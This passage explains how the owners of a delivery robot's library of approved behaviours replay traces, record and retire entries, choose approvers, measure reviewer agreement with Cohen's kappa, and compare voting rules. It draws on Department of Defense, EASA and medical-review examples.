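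4. **Replay old traces.** A new entry can make the checker accept runs that it used to flag. The owners run stored traces through the old and new libraries and look at every verdict that changes. If a run outside a dead end now passes, the entry is too broad.

5. **Record the approval.** The record names the approvers and anyone who objected. It identifies the versions of the policy, description map and matching rule, states the conditions, and links to the evidence. The Department of Defense recommends writing down the acceptable range of behaviour and the tolerated risk before deployment. A review date prevents the approval from lasting indefinitely by default.

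6. **Retire the entry when its basis no longer holds.** The owners remove it if its requirement changes, its conditions no longer exist or new evidence contradicts the old.

An entry can become invalid even if the policy stays the same. The Department of Defense gives the example of an autonomous vehicle designed for American roads that the military later needs in the United Kingdom, where traffic drives on the left. Users may also give a system a new job, as when military crews began using the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets, against moving vehicles. If the robot's users start using it to deliver hot drinks, the evidence from parcel deliveries may not apply.

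Lack of use is a poor reason to retire an entry such as an emergency stop. Before removing any entry, the owners should check what depends on it. If they convert the nearest waiting bay into a cupboard and retire permission to wait there, the lift fallback may have nowhere to send the robot. Removing an entry changes only the checker, so unless the owners also retrain the policy, it will keep proposing the retired behaviour and the checker will have to intervene each time.

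### Who should approve, and what if they disagree?

One view is that independent reviewers should decide, because developers tend to test for the problems they already have in mind. Agogino and colleagues warn that a lack of independence between testing and development can bias the results. The Department of Defense describes how experts examined flight-test plans for an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Although the aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, the experts found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. One concern was that the manoeuvre for handing control back to a human might itself be unsafe. A single case does not show how often such reviews find further issues, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that the method's results vary with the skill of the people using it.

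The argument for giving developers a large role is that outsiders may not understand the system well enough. According to the Department of Defense, many experienced testers lack training in autonomy, and many autonomy specialists lack experience of military testing. Manufacturers may also refuse to share important data with government evaluators because they consider it proprietary. Without the training data, an independent reviewer can judge the robot's runs but can explain little of its behaviour.

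Others give the decision to senior officials, who can be held accountable for it. Directive 3000.09 requires three senior defence officials to approve an autonomous weapon system covered by its review process before formal development, and requires approval by three officials again before fielding. Officials at that level have to rely on evidence that other people selected and summarised. The people who live with the system also have a claim to a say in the decision. Passengers know better than engineers whether a nine-second wait at the lift is acceptable, though they may not know what the robot would do in a fire.

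Experts can also disagree about the same behaviour, sometimes because they are using different standards. Agogino and colleagues collect several definitions of robustness. One requires that small changes in input cause only small changes in output. Another requires that a system maintain its performance in all foreseeable conditions. A robot that gradually slows to a halt as smoke thickens could satisfy the first definition and fail the second. Before voting again, its approvers should decide which property they need.

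In other cases the judgement itself is difficult. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), by Elmore and colleagues, compared the diagnoses of 115 pathologists with those of an expert panel. The pathologists agreed with the panel 75% of the time overall and 96% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a category between harmless and cancerous. People approving robot behaviours may similarly agree on the obvious cases and disagree on the borderline ones, where their judgement matters most.

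A simple agreement rate can hide this. Suppose two reviewers watch 100 runs. Both approve 85, both reject 3, and each rejects 6 that the other approves. They agree on 88% of runs, but each approves 91%, so independent choices at those rates would agree on 0.91² + 0.09², or about 84%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.27.

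A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Of the 15 runs that worried at least one reviewer, only 3 worried both.

The voting rule then matters. Suppose each of five reviewers independently rejects 5% of good entries and approves 30% of bad ones.

| Rule | Good entries rejected | Bad entries approved |
|---|---|---|
| All five must approve | 23% | 0.2% |
| A majority must approve | 0.1% | 16% |

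Unanimity suits behaviours that could injure someone, and a majority may be enough where a mistake would only delay a parcel. Real reviewers who see the same video or report to the same manager will make some of the same mistakes, so extra votes help less than these figures suggest. Asking for written judgements before any discussion helps keep them independent. If reviewers disagree about a behaviour only under certain conditions, the owners can approve the part that everyone accepts, such as reversing in empty corridors, and leave the rest out of the library.

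Reviewers may also start approving everything. EASA warns that people can rely too much on a system's output and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. There is evidence of a similar habit in hospitals. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. One likely cause was the alerts' low specificity, since people who see many unimportant warnings have reason to expect more of the same.

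But a high approval rate may only mean that most proposals are good. The owners can test the reviewers by occasionally submitting entries with known faults, such as a lift entry without a time limit, and removing them before they reach the working library. If reviewers catch 14 out of 20, their estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. If the rate is too low, sending reviewers fewer proposals may help more than requiring another signature. Routine changes can go through a plan approved in advance, which leaves reviewers more time for entries that could hurt someone.
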